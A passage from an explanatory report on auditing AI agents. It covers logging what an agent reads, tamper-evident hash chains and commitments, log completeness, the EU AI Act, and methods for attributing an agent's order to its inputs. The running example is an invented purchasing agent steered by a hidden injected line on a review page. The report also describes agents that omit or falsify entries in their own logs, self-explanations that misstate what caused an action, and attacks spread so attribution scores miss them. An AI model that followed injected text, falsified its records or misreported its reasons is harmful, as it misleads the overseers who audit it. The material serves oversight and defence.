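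The operating system can log which files a process opens, which programs it starts, and which connections it makes. This would reveal the 40 pages that the script read and any cached copies. But the log shows only that a process opened a file, and an ordinary program opens hundreds of files unrelated to the task. An investigator would still need other evidence that a file's contents entered the agent's context.

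The table compares the three positions, assuming that the proxy decrypts web traffic and doesn't record the context sent to the model.

| What the agent read | Hook on tool results | Network proxy | Operating system log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page fetched by the browser tool | The text as inserted | The page as the server sent it | The connection |
| Page fetched with a shell command | Whatever the command printed | The page as the server sent it | The command and the connection |
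| Search run by the model provider | Whatever the provider returned | The exchange with the provider | The connection |
| Screenshot of a page | The image | The page's code | The image file, if the software saved one |
| Local or cached file | The text, if a tool with a hook opened it | Nothing | The file's name and the time |
| Files read by a script | The script's output | Nothing | The files' names and the time |

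A hook gives the best evidence of exposure, while the proxy and the operating system help find reads the hook missed. None of the three captures the pages behind a provider-run search. A company that needs those pages has to get them from the provider, or turn off the provider's search and give the agent a search tool it runs itself.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Once the checkpoint has written its entries, the company needs a way to detect later edits. A common method is a hash chain like the one in ContextNest, where each hash also covers the previous one:

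hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the purchasing agent's log has four entries, and somebody later deletes page B's hidden line from entry 2. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier page A | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| 2. Review page B | 8c02 | d95e |
| 3. Price list C | b7e4 | 10ab |
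| 4. Failed fetch of policy D | 52d9 | e6c3 |

An auditor checks the log by recomputing the chain from the start. Entry 1 gives 3f1a, which matches the log. The edited entry 2 gives d95e, but the log still lists 8c02, which reveals the edit. If the editor also replaces 8c02 with d95e, the mismatch moves to entry 3. Its listed hash, b7e4, was computed from the old value 8c02, and the auditor now gets 10ab. Correcting entry 3 causes the same mismatch at entry 4.

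Correcting entry 4 as well removes the last mismatch. Someone who controls the whole log can therefore edit page B's entry, recompute three hashes, and produce a chain in which every hash is correct. This takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret.

The auditor can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the log with an earlier value that the editor couldn't change. If the company's accountants received h₄ = 52d9 on the day of the order, they can see that the rewritten chain ends in e6c3 instead. They don't need the other hashes, because h₄ depends on all four entries. A copy of h₁ wouldn't reveal the rewrite, because the entry for page A is unchanged.

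A hash held outside the company protects only the entries recorded before it. If the accountants received h₃ and nothing later, the company could still alter or delete entry 4. The version histories in ContextNest have the same weakness. A company that runs its own vault could rewrite the history of policy D and compute new chain hashes to match, unless someone else had kept an old hash.

Digital signatures help detect tampering by outsiders. The logging software signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But whoever holds the private key can also sign a rewritten log. As Li and colleagues point out, agent software often writes its own transcript, which weakens the transcript as evidence.

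### Commitments held by the user

Hua and colleagues built a system that gives outside parties a hash of the agent's log while the agent is still working. The system is part of an insurance scheme. A company that provides an agent promises, for example, that the agent will never email anyone outside an approved list, and deposits money to back the promise. If a user finds a violation and files a claim, an independent verifier examines the log, and a program on a public blockchain pays the user if the claim is right. The provider keeps the log and has a reason to alter it, because the provider loses money if the log shows a violation.

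After every record, the system signs a commitment and sends it to the user. The commitment contains the session's identifier s, the number of records so far n, and a hash of all of them:

(s, n, hₙ), where hₙ = H(e₁, …, eₙ)

Hua and colleagues call this a checkpoint, in the sense used for tamper-evident logs. They rehash the whole log from the start, which has the same effect as linking each hash to the one before. If a user holds the commitment for n = 4 and the provider then edits the entry for page B, the hash of the first four entries will no longer match. The count prevents the provider from dropping entry 4 unnoticed.

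The user receives only hashes, which can't restore a page, so the provider has to keep the full records. This could tempt a provider to get rid of an embarrassing log. Under the payment rules Hua and colleagues propose, if the provider can't supply a matching log within three days of a claim, the user is paid as if the log had shown a violation.

For users who don't keep their commitments, the system also publishes some of them on the blockchain. By default, it does so after 10 new records, or when the oldest unpublished record is 30 seconds old. In the tests, records waited about 12 seconds on average. During that time, the provider could alter a record without leaving evidence, unless the user had kept a signed commitment covering it.

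Recording and committing took less than 20 milliseconds per tool call, or less than 80 with signed commitments, and cost less than one US cent per session in blockchain fees. For OpenClaw, the signatures added about 1.3% to the time the agent needed for each tool call. The researchers also tried 16 claims across 13 sessions on a live blockchain. This trial shows that the procedure works from end to end, but it is too small to show how well the procedure would withstand determined cheating.

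The record's completeness, however, depends on Hua and colleagues' assumptions that the provider has installed the recording software correctly on every path and that the agent can't bypass it. They exclude modified harnesses and work delegated to another agent that lacks the software. If page B entered the context through a provider-run search, every commitment would verify, but none would cover the page.

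### Five properties of a useful log

An unaltered log can still lack what an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identifies five properties a log must have before it can support a judgement about what an agent did. The table applies them to the laptop order.

| Property | General question | Question for the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Does the log contain the fetch of page B and the text it returned? |
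| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | Does it show failed attempts, blocked pages, approvals and handovers between agents? |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply with the rules? | Does it contain every field that the company's rules depend on? |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Does it connect the order to both agents and the person who asked for the laptops? |
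| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Would a change to the entry for page B be detectable? |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability by the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of required details that are preserved for each one. In their example, the entry for a database query omits the query's arguments and the returned data, so the log covers the action but nobody can reconstruct it. An entry that lists page B's address without its text has the same defect.

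A missing detail can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a company requires a person to approve any order that an agent places after reading an untrusted page. If the log has no trust labels or other evidence of whether a page was trusted, an auditor can't determine whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues call this outcome "undecidable" and distinguish it from compliance and violation. Adding more entries wouldn't help if they lacked the same information.

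In the insurance tests, Hua and colleagues looked for violations in three benchmarks, and their system detected at least one in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. The overall rate rose to 79.8% after they changed the harness in two of the benchmarks to record approvals and other security-relevant events as structured data. In τ³-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the rate rose from 16–19% to 58–63%, depending on the model.

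These rates depend on how well the researchers identified the real violations. For the two benchmarks with changed harnesses, they used a majority vote of three language models, which agreed with human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs. The rules also concerned actions such as refunds and emails, so the rates don't measure how well the system records what an agent reads. Still, an improvement this large suggests that missing fields were a bigger problem than missed actions.

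Nian and colleagues grade evidence integrity on four levels:

- 0: no protection
- 1: append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries
- 2: hash-chained
- 3: signed

This scale works for comparing storage methods, but a buyer could take a grade to mean more than it does. A signed log gets the top grade even if the company under investigation holds the only key. The grade also doesn't depend on how many entries are missing, which Nian and colleagues measure separately.

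Their framework has a smaller gap for passive resources. It counts file operations, database queries and external requests as actions worth recording, so it covers most reading. Its list of examples doesn't include tool descriptions, which can also influence an agent.

### Why an intact log may be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., October 2026) extends this framework from single actions to general claims such as "every action is logged". A claim is auditable if, before anyone looks at the evidence, it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

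The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". If the claim is that every action complied with a policy, one proven violation is enough for a verdict of "contradicted". A verdict of "supported" requires evidence that the records include every relevant action and that each one complied.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented case in which an agent sends emails for a firm. The agent's log has a hash chain and valid signatures, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway lists four from the same account. Perhaps the agent sent the extra email by a route that the logging software doesn't cover, or the software lost the entry. An employee could also have sent it by hand from that account. Checking the log's hashes can't show which of these happened, and nothing in the log indicates that a fourth email exists.

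Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method can establish that a log is complete by examining only the log. Their argument applies to reading. Suppose the log lists supplier page A and price list C. The agent may have read only those two, or it may also have read review page B, which the harness left out of the log. The log is identical in both cases but complete only in the first. A method that examines only the log must give the same answer in both, so it cannot establish that the log is complete.

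Outside commitments don't help with this. If page B never had an entry, no hash ever covered it, and the accountants' copy of the final hash will still match. *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai and others that Zhao and colleagues cite, tested a hash chain on a log that a harness kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers introduced, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

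To find missing entries, financial auditors start from outside evidence, such as confirmations from other companies, and check whether each item appears in the books. For agents, Zhao and colleagues recommend a second record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes. The auditor should compare the two records in both directions, because an item in only one could be an omission from the other or an entry for something that never happened.

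Zhao and colleagues' third condition is that an independent server should record who gave an approval and exactly what it covered. A message in the agent's own interface showing that a person clicked "approve" is weak evidence. For the laptop order, the server's record would include the supplier and the number of laptops, so that an approval for supplier A couldn't pass as one for supplier B.

The proofs assume that the independent record is accurate and that the agent's team may omit actions but never invents them. Real logs can contain both errors and invented actions. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on a working agent, so nobody yet knows how long such an audit takes or how often it would end in "undecidable".

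### "We log everything the agent reads"

Suppose a vendor tells the purchasing company that it logs everything its agent reads. Nobody can check this claim as stated, because "reads" could mean requested, fetched or inserted, and "logs" could mean keeping the full text or only an address. The vendor also hasn't specified a time period or a second record to compare the log against.

An auditable version could be:

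*For every call the purchasing agent made to its model in October 2026, the ingestion log has an entry for each piece of outside text or image in the context, with its source, the portion inserted and a content hash.*

The agent's software writes the ingestion log, so somebody else has to write the record it is compared with. In the invented email case, the mail gateway can supply that record because every external message has to pass through it. A web proxy can't do the same for reading, because local files bypass it and many fetched pages never reach the context. The connection to the model is a much closer equivalent, since everything the harness shows the model has to pass over it. The model provider or a team that doesn't run the agent could record that traffic.

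The auditor would then take each piece of outside material in the recorded contexts and look for it in the ingestion log. The possible results include:

| Evidence | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| A context contains text from page B, and the ingestion log has no entry for it | Contradicted |
| The proxy shows a fetch of page B, but neither the contexts nor the ingestion log contain it | Not contradicted, because the model didn't receive the page |
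| The ingestion log matches its signatures, but no record of the contexts exists | Undecidable |
| Every piece of outside material in a complete record of the contexts has a correct entry | Supported |

The second row depends on the record of the contexts being complete. If the provider had deleted that day's contexts, the fetch in the proxy's log would only be a lead. Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days, so an auditor who relied on the provider's copy couldn't wait for the annual audit.

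This method still misses pages from provider-run search, because the provider adds them after the harness has sent the context. If the provider won't supply those pages, the vendor can't support the claim for agents that use provider-run search. It could instead make the weaker but checkable claim that it logs everything its own harness inserts into the context.

Zhao and colleagues argue that no audit can establish that a log is "tamper-proof", a claim vendors sometimes make. Matching hashes and outside commitments can show that the committed entries haven't changed, and a second record can reveal missing ones, but an event that bypassed both records would go undetected.

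### The IETF draft on agent conversations

Logs are easier to compare if they use the same format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Each record describes one session and the model used, then lists entries, which can be messages, tool calls, tool results, the model's written reasoning, or system events such as a change of permissions.

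If the purchasing agent fetched page B with a browser tool, the page's text would go into the output field of a tool result. A shared identifier would connect the result to the call that requested it. The format has no standard fields for the raw page, the conversion software, the portion inserted or a trust label, but developers can add their own. A page from a provider-run search would appear only if the recording software had received it.

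The whole record goes into a signed envelope. Birkholz and colleagues write in the draft that a valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. Nobody can detect changes made before signing, they add, and an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. IETF slides about the draft include a stronger claim, listing "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" as a benefit.

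The draft has a field that identifies the recording software separately from the agent, which helps an auditor judge how independent the record is. It also requires software that writes a record during a conversation to sign it only at the end or at set points, so a long session could go unsigned for hours. Hua and colleagues instead sign after every entry. Birkholz and colleagues recommend registering a record with an outside service that issues receipts, so that the signer can't later dispute its time or existence.

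The proposal is at an early stage. The first version, from February 2026, expired on 29 August, and a new one followed two days later. No IETF working group has adopted it, which is why its file name still carries an author's name. In July, the group working on vCon, a format for storing conversations, heard a presentation about it as a possible extension (IETF, 2026). Another IETF draft describes how to put these agent records inside a vCon file. Developers can try the format now, but a company can't assume that its vendors support it.

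### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Birkholz and colleagues designed their format partly to meet legal requirements for logging, including those in the EU AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, who take account of the 2026 amendments, the requirement applies from these dates:

| High-risk system | Article 12 applies from |
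|---|---|
| AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. One that reads job applications and ranks the candidates probably does, so Article 12 would apply to it from December 2027. Article 12 probably wouldn't apply to an agent that orders laptops, even if it used the same model and harness.

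Birkholz and colleagues state that all AI-specific frameworks require inputs and outputs to be recorded, but the rule they cite from Article 12 gives limited support for recording what an agent reads. It covers only input data that led to a match, and, as they explain later in the draft, it applies to biometric identification systems.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 refers to events that are relevant for identifying risks. An injection in a job application could well be such an event, because it could lead the agent to rank the wrong candidate first. But that is an interpretation, and the article doesn't specify whether the log must contain the application's text, a hash of it, or only the time the agent opened it. Zhao and colleagues similarly object that the article requires logging without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

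Technical standards may fill in some of this. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September.

Companies also have to keep the logs. Birkholz and colleagues say Article 19 of the Act sets a minimum of six months, and they recommend at least 12 months to satisfy most of the frameworks they compared. If a rejected applicant complained after eight months, a company that kept its logs for only the legal minimum might have no record of what the hiring agent had read.

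## Why a record of inputs does not show which one caused an action

Suppose the purchasing company's ingestion log is complete and nobody has altered it. It lists every resource that entered the agent's context, and the stored copy of review page B includes the hidden line. An investigator might reason as follows:

1. Review page B was in the context when the agent placed the order.
2. The page contained an instruction to order from supplier B.
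3. The agent ordered from supplier B.
4. Therefore the instruction caused the order.

The log establishes the first three statements, but the conclusion follows only if the agent would have been less likely to order from supplier B without the instruction. If price list C showed that supplier B was cheapest, the agent might have placed the same order without it.

The log can't establish this premise, because it describes one run and the premise is about another run that never took place. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that when agents work together, a log can record that one agent sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

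If the agent had paid into a bank account whose number appeared only on page B, it would be clear without an experiment that the number came from that page. But the name of supplier B could have come from several of the pages.

Even the account number would explain only where the money went, because the agent might have decided to pay for some other reason. Wang and colleagues therefore separate what made a step happen at all from what shaped its details. An investigator has to say which part of an action needs explaining, such as the decision to order, the choice of supplier or the number of laptops. The discussion below is about the choice of supplier B.

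### Exposure, influence, support and responsibility

An investigator has to distinguish exposure and influence from support and responsibility. Exposure means that a resource was in the context when the agent acted, and influence means that it changed the probability of the action. A resource supports a claim or action that it justifies, even if it had no influence. Responsibility belongs to people and organisations, who have to answer for the outcome.

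Exposure, influence, support and responsibility require different evidence. A record of the agent's context shows what it was exposed to. Showing that a resource influenced the agent requires comparing runs with and without that resource. Wang and colleagues explain that a third party can judge whether a passage supports a claim by reading only the passage and the claim, and that a passage can support a claim even if no agent ever opened it. Responsibility depends on facts about people, such as what they intended and what they could have prevented.

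Any two of the four can come apart:

| Pair | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Exposure and influence | Policy D was in the context, but the agent would have chosen the same supplier without it |
| Exposure and support | The hidden line was in the context but gave no good reason to choose supplier B |
| Influence and support | An accurate price list justified the choice, but the agent ignored the list and followed the hidden line |
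| Exposure and responsibility | The agent read an honest page about laptop batteries, whose author doesn't have to answer for the order |
| Influence and responsibility | An accurate "sold out" notice turned the agent away from supplier A, but supplier A isn't to blame for what supplier B delivered |
| Support and responsibility | A buyer's guide that the agent never opened would have justified the choice, but its author has nothing to answer for |

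Influence and support are the easiest pair to confuse, because people expect an agent's reasons to be what caused it to act. But Wang and colleagues noted that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it, and the AI Village's empty contact list was close to being an example.

The observation doesn't apply to every false memory. Under the survey's detailed definition, someone judging support assumes the content is true and decides whether it would justify the action. A false note that supplier B is cheapest would pass this test, so an investigator has to check separately whether a supporting text is true.

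A source can also be true and influence an action without having the authority to determine it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must email a contract to Alice. The context contains her address from a trusted directory, an old address from memory, and a note from an unknown source naming other recipients. The old address has no bearing on whether to send an email, but it conflicts with the directory on where to send it. The researchers therefore assess each source's authority separately for every part of an action.

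### The remove-and-rerun test

The most direct way to measure influence is to delete one input, run the agent again many times, and see how much less often it takes the action. In symbols, the influence of page B is

P(action | all inputs) − P(action | all inputs except B)

If the result is 0.60, the agent takes the action 60 percentage points more often with page B than without it. A negative result means the page made the action less likely.

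This idea is much older than AI agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the philosopher David Lewis's view of a cause as something that makes a difference to what happens. For events that involve chance, Lewis proposed that one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. In his example, a bomb explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks, and somebody turns a dial that makes this more likely. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion even though the bomb might have exploded anyway.

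The test measures a tendency across many runs, but an investigator usually needs to explain a single order. Suppose 90 out of 100 runs with page B end in an order from supplier B, compared with 60 out of 100 without it. If the page never steered the agent away from supplier B, about 30 of the 90 orders would not have happened without it. The test can't show whether the order under investigation was one of those 30.

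### When either page would have been enough

Removing one input at a time works badly when two inputs both make the same action more likely. Suppose supplier page A contains a notice that supplier A has sold out, and review page B contains the hidden line. Price list C, which shows supplier A as slightly cheaper, stays in the context throughout, as does policy D. The probabilities below are invented.

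| Pages in the context | Probability that the agent chooses supplier B |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| Only A | 0.87 |
| Only B | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Pages A and B together raised the probability of the action from 0.05 to 0.90. Removing only page A lowers it to 0.88, and removing only page B lowers it to 0.87. An investigator who tested the pages one at a time would measure effects of 0.02 and 0.03 and conclude that neither page mattered much.

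Philosophers call this symmetrical overdetermination, and their usual example is a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. No single shot made a difference to the death, but it would be odd to say that none of them caused it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought such cases were a poor test of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Hitchcock (2007), writing in the *Philosophical Review*, notes that many others count them as counterexamples to the idea that an effect must depend on its cause. He finds none of the proposed solutions entirely satisfactory, so AI researchers have no accepted solution to use.

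Agents are likely to meet this problem often because web pages repeat one another. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, compare it to asking three people the way to a café. The first says to turn left, the second says the same, and the third says to turn right. The researchers argue that a good explanation of the left turn should mainly credit the first person, since the second added nothing new.

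Their own measure instead scores each input by the information it adds to all the others, and they prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. This is useful for deciding which text to cut from a context, but it would be dangerous for an investigator, because an attacker could reduce an injection's score to zero by including it twice.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm by groups of agents, describes "attribution laundering". An adversary deliberately spreads a harmful act over several interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. Somebody who planted the same line on ten review pages would get a similar result.

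Removing both pages at once shows the full effect of 0.85, but the investigator has to guess which pages to remove together, and 20 inputs already make 190 pairs. Grouping pages by author, or by the supplier they recommend, is a sensible start. In the invented case, grouping by author would have missed the overlap because different people wrote the notice and the hidden line.

### When both pages are needed

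The opposite problem arises when neither page has much effect alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company asks for laptops by Friday from the cheapest supplier that can deliver on time. Supplier page A now shows that supplier A needs six weeks, and review page B has no hidden line and reports that supplier B delivers the next day. Supplier B is more expensive, so the agent needs both facts to prefer it.

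| Pages in the context | Probability that the agent chooses supplier B |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 |
| Only A | 0.10 |
| Only B | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing either page lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.10, so each page scores 0.70 on the test. The scores add up to 1.40, but the two pages together raised the probability by only 0.75.

Each score correctly measures what would have happened without that page, but the scores are not shares of the total. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent fails only if two separate steps both go wrong. Each step then gets nearly full credit for the failure, and the scores add up to about 2.

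Sardianos and colleagues propose a number that tells the two situations apart. They subtract the sum of the individual effects from the joint effect and divide the result by the joint effect. They designed it for agents, but the same calculation works for pages:

- Either page is enough: (0.85 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.94
- Both pages are needed: (0.75 − 1.40) / 0.75 = −0.87

A value near 1 indicates that the individual scores do not capture a large joint effect. A value of zero or below means that removing single inputs could have prevented much of the effect. The researchers say that nobody has calibrated the measure or studied it in cases where some causes are redundant and others aren't.

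### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it, gives more reasonable shares in both cases. The method adds the pages to the context one at a time and measures how much each one raises the probability of the action. Because a page's contribution depends on which pages are already there, the method averages it over every possible order.

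In the case where either page was enough, adding page A first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.87, a gain of 0.82. Adding it second raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.90, a gain of 0.02. The average is 0.42. Here are the results for both cases:

| Case and page | Gain if added first | Gain if added second | Shapley share | Remove-and-rerun score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, page A | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
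| Either is enough, page B | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Both are needed, page A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.70 |
| Both are needed, page B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.70 |

The shares now add up to the total effect, which is 0.85 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that this method is the only one that satisfies four standard conditions. Three of them are that the shares add up to the total, inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and an input that never contributes gets nothing.

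The advantage also holds for larger groups. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three agents that give the same perfect answer. Removing any one changes nothing, so all three get zero credit, while the Shapley method gives each a third. *TracLLM* (2025) includes a proof that the relevant inputs get a share above zero both when any one of them is enough and when all of them are needed.

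A Shapley share is harder to interpret than a removal score, though. Nearly all of page A's share of 0.42 comes from the gain of 0.82 in runs without page B, but page B was in the context when the agent ordered. The share is therefore not the probability that page A caused the order.

Liao and colleagues show that the choice of average can matter. An old address may have no effect while a trusted directory result is present, but determine the recipient if the directory lookup fails. They therefore calculate one result starting from an almost empty context, one staying close to the full context, and a Shapley average over everything in between. Results close to the full context seem the most relevant for explaining a past order, but someone trying to prevent the next bad order should also look at the contexts with missing information.

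They also tested how often such hidden dependence appears. In 450 artificial tasks, they removed one piece of valid evidence and checked whether unauthorised material then caused the model to answer incorrectly. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model was right with the full context, wrong without the valid evidence, and right again when they also removed the unauthorised material. Removing only the unauthorised material from the full context would probably have revealed no error. The tasks were designed to provoke such errors, so the figure doesn't indicate how often they happen in practice.

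The share of the effect assigned to each input also depends on how the investigator divides up the inputs. If ten pages carried the same hidden line and any one of them was enough to cause the action, each would get about a tenth of the effect. A ranking by share could then put a legitimate price list above all ten. Adding up the shares of pages by the same author avoids this, but only if the ingestion log identifies the author.

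The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Every input can be in the context or out of it, so n inputs make 2ⁿ combinations. Liao and colleagues could test all 256 combinations because each of their tasks had eight inputs. Testing an agent that has read 20 resources would require 1,048,576 combinations. At 100 one-minute runs per combination, this would take about 200 years on a single machine. Researchers therefore estimate the shares from a random sample of orders, which adds another source of error.

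### Pre-emption

One cause can also stop another from operating, which philosophers call pre-emption. In the standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The second sees the first fire and holds back. The first assassin killed the dictator, but the dictator would have died anyway, because the second would have fired if the first had not.

The same thing happens if the agent reads the hidden line on page B, chooses supplier B, and stops looking. Without page B, it would have read a second review site and made the same choice. The remove-and-rerun test gives page B a score near zero, and the second site doesn't appear in the log.

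Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of events between the cause and the effect. The bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin, and the dictator's death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has held back. An agent's log contains similar intermediate steps. If the agent wrote "I will order from supplier B" right after reading page B, an investigator can test whether that sentence depended on the page and whether the order depended on the sentence. Some philosophers deny that when one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first always causes the third, so two positive results are good evidence but not proof.

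Sardianos and colleagues use a different technique, based on a definition of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. During the rerun, they hold selected other events as they were in the original run. If the agent didn't visit the second review site in the original run, the software prevents it from doing so in the rerun, which makes the effect of page B visible. This doesn't help when pages A and B were both in the context, because page B still scores 0.03 when page A is held in place.

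### Random variation

So far the probabilities have been given. In practice, an investigator has to estimate them by running the agent repeatedly and counting. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs in which the agent chose supplier B with and without a page, and there are n runs of each kind, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

For shares of 0.90 and 0.87, this interval excludes zero only with at least about 870 runs of each kind. Even with that many, about half of such experiments would miss a true difference of 0.03 by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the investigator would need about 1,770 runs of each kind. Ten runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference between 0.80 and 0.10.

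The test needs the most runs when scores are small, but small scores are misleading when several pages push the agent toward the same action.

Turning off the randomness isn't always possible. Shah points out that models run by a provider can give varying answers even at a temperature of 0, which should make them always choose the most likely word. The answers can vary because the rounding of numbers depends on how many requests the provider's computers process together. Some of the newest models don't let users set the temperature. A provider may also change a model without announcing it. If this prevents a valid rerun, Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim.

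### How removal changes the rest of the run

An agent that doesn't find page B may search again, find another review, or order without one. The investigator can allow for this in two ways, each suited to a different question.

One method is to rerun the agent from the point where it read page B and let it make every later decision afresh. This measures the page's total effect, including any effect on what the agent reads next. But chance then affects every later step again. Shah warns that this can make an irrelevant early step look important, because rerunning from that step also repeats the later one that mattered. He suggests looking for the last step at which a fresh decision still clearly changes the outcome.

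A full rerun also needs material that the ingestion log may not have. The investigator has to replace the real tools with recorded responses so that the agent doesn't buy more laptops each time. The log contains only the pages the agent opened in the original run, so if the agent opens a different review site in the rerun, the investigator has no recorded page to give it, and the live page may have changed.

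The investigator can instead delete page B from the final context and leave everything else as it was. This takes less computation because each run needs only one call to the model. But the rest of the context may still include information from the page. If the agent wrote "reviewers recommend supplier B" at step 3, that sentence remains at step 5 and can lead to the same order. The investigator would then underestimate the page's influence unless they also removed whatever the agent had written because of it, which is hard to identify.

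### What replaces the page

An investigator who removes a page always replaces it with something, even if only an empty result, and the score depends on the replacement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent chooses supplier B in 90% of runs with the original page B. It chooses B in 86% of runs if the investigator deletes only the hidden line, and in 40% if they delete the whole page.

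The hidden line then has an influence of 0.04, and the whole page has an influence of 0.50. Most of the page's effect comes from the genuine part of the review. An investigator who deleted the whole page and attributed the resulting change to the injection would greatly overstate the injection's influence.

Using a different replacement changes what the test measures. An error message might make the agent more cautious or prompt it to search again. A review of another product would show the effect of this particular review rather than of having a review. Sardianos and colleagues remove an event so that later steps find nothing there, rather than an error. That is a reasonable default, but an agent that requested a page also learns something from its absence. Since no replacement is neutral, a score is meaningful only alongside the replacement text.

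### Knowledge from training

A model also has information from its training, which the investigator can't remove by editing the context. If the training data included many favourable articles about supplier B, the agent might choose supplier B whether or not it read price list C. The list would get a low score even though it supports the choice.

A low score can therefore mean that a page was irrelevant or that the model already knew what the page contained. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether attribution methods can distinguish these cases. They further trained three models on a set of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with passages, half from those texts and half from texts left out of the training. They adapted four attribution methods to sort the passages into the two groups, and all four did about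 as well as chance.

The additional training also changed which passages scored highest, though the questions and passages were the same. An influence score therefore depends on the model as well as the page, which is another reason to rerun the exact model version that placed the order.

The model may still have used the page. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of questions that models could answer either from a given text or from their training. A tool for detecting which source a model had used identified the text in 87.1% of cases. If the tool is right, models often use a page even when they could give the same answer without it. In those cases, the remove-and-rerun test would show almost no effect from the page.

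### The agent's own explanation

It would take much less work to ask the agent why it chose supplier B, or to read the reasoning it wrote before ordering. Some tools rely on such explanations. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that looks for the source of an agent's mistakes, using the agent's written reasoning as the main evidence because it often cites a source with phrases such as "According to the KB" (the knowledge base).

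An agent's own account of why it acted is convenient but can be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions. They class links based on such accounts as "declared", the weakest kind of evidence in their scheme. Sardianos and colleagues exclude these accounts from their causal analysis. They keep them on file as something the investigation has to explain, and cite 2023 research in which models' written explanations didn't match what had determined their answers.

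Suppose the purchasing agent wrote, "According to price list C, supplier B is cheapest." This may be true and a good reason to choose supplier B, but it may not be why the agent did so. The model produced that sentence, like the rest of its output, from a context that included the hidden line. That line might also have told the agent to justify the order by price.

Such an explanation is still useful because it suggests an experiment. The investigator can edit price list C so that supplier A is cheapest and run the agent again. If the agent now chooses supplier A, that is good evidence for the stated reason. If it still chooses supplier B, price can't be the whole explanation.

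### Who is responsible

Even an accurate measure of influence wouldn't show who is responsible for the order. The candidates include whoever wrote page B, the company that operated the agent, and the developer of the model or the harness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* separates the question of which events were causes from the grounds on which the law limits responsibility. Influence scores are relevant to the first question, but they contain no information about anyone's intentions or duties.

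In the case where either page was enough, page A scored 0.02 and page B scored 0.03. On page A, supplier A had accurately stated that its laptops were sold out. On page B, someone had planted a hidden instruction to divert other people's money. The scores are almost equal, but only the person who planted the instruction did anything wrong, and supplier A's lack of stock hardly excuses that.

The company might be at fault for something that isn't an input. It may have let the agent spend money without approval after the agent had read pages written by strangers. Or the approval rule in policy D may never have reached the context because the file server failed. Philosophers discuss similar cases of causation by absence, such as plants dying because a gardener didn't water them. An investigator can test the effect of the missing policy by adding it and running the agent again. If the agent then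 asks a manager first, the policy's absence mattered. This test doesn't show whether the company should have made the agent stop when the file server failed.

To assess the developer's role, the investigator could run the same context through other models. If most of them ignore the hidden line, the choice of model made a difference. That alone doesn't show that the developer was negligent, since every model sometimes follows an injection. The developer's responsibility would also depend on what it knew about this weakness, what it told its customers, and whether the company had switched off a safeguard.

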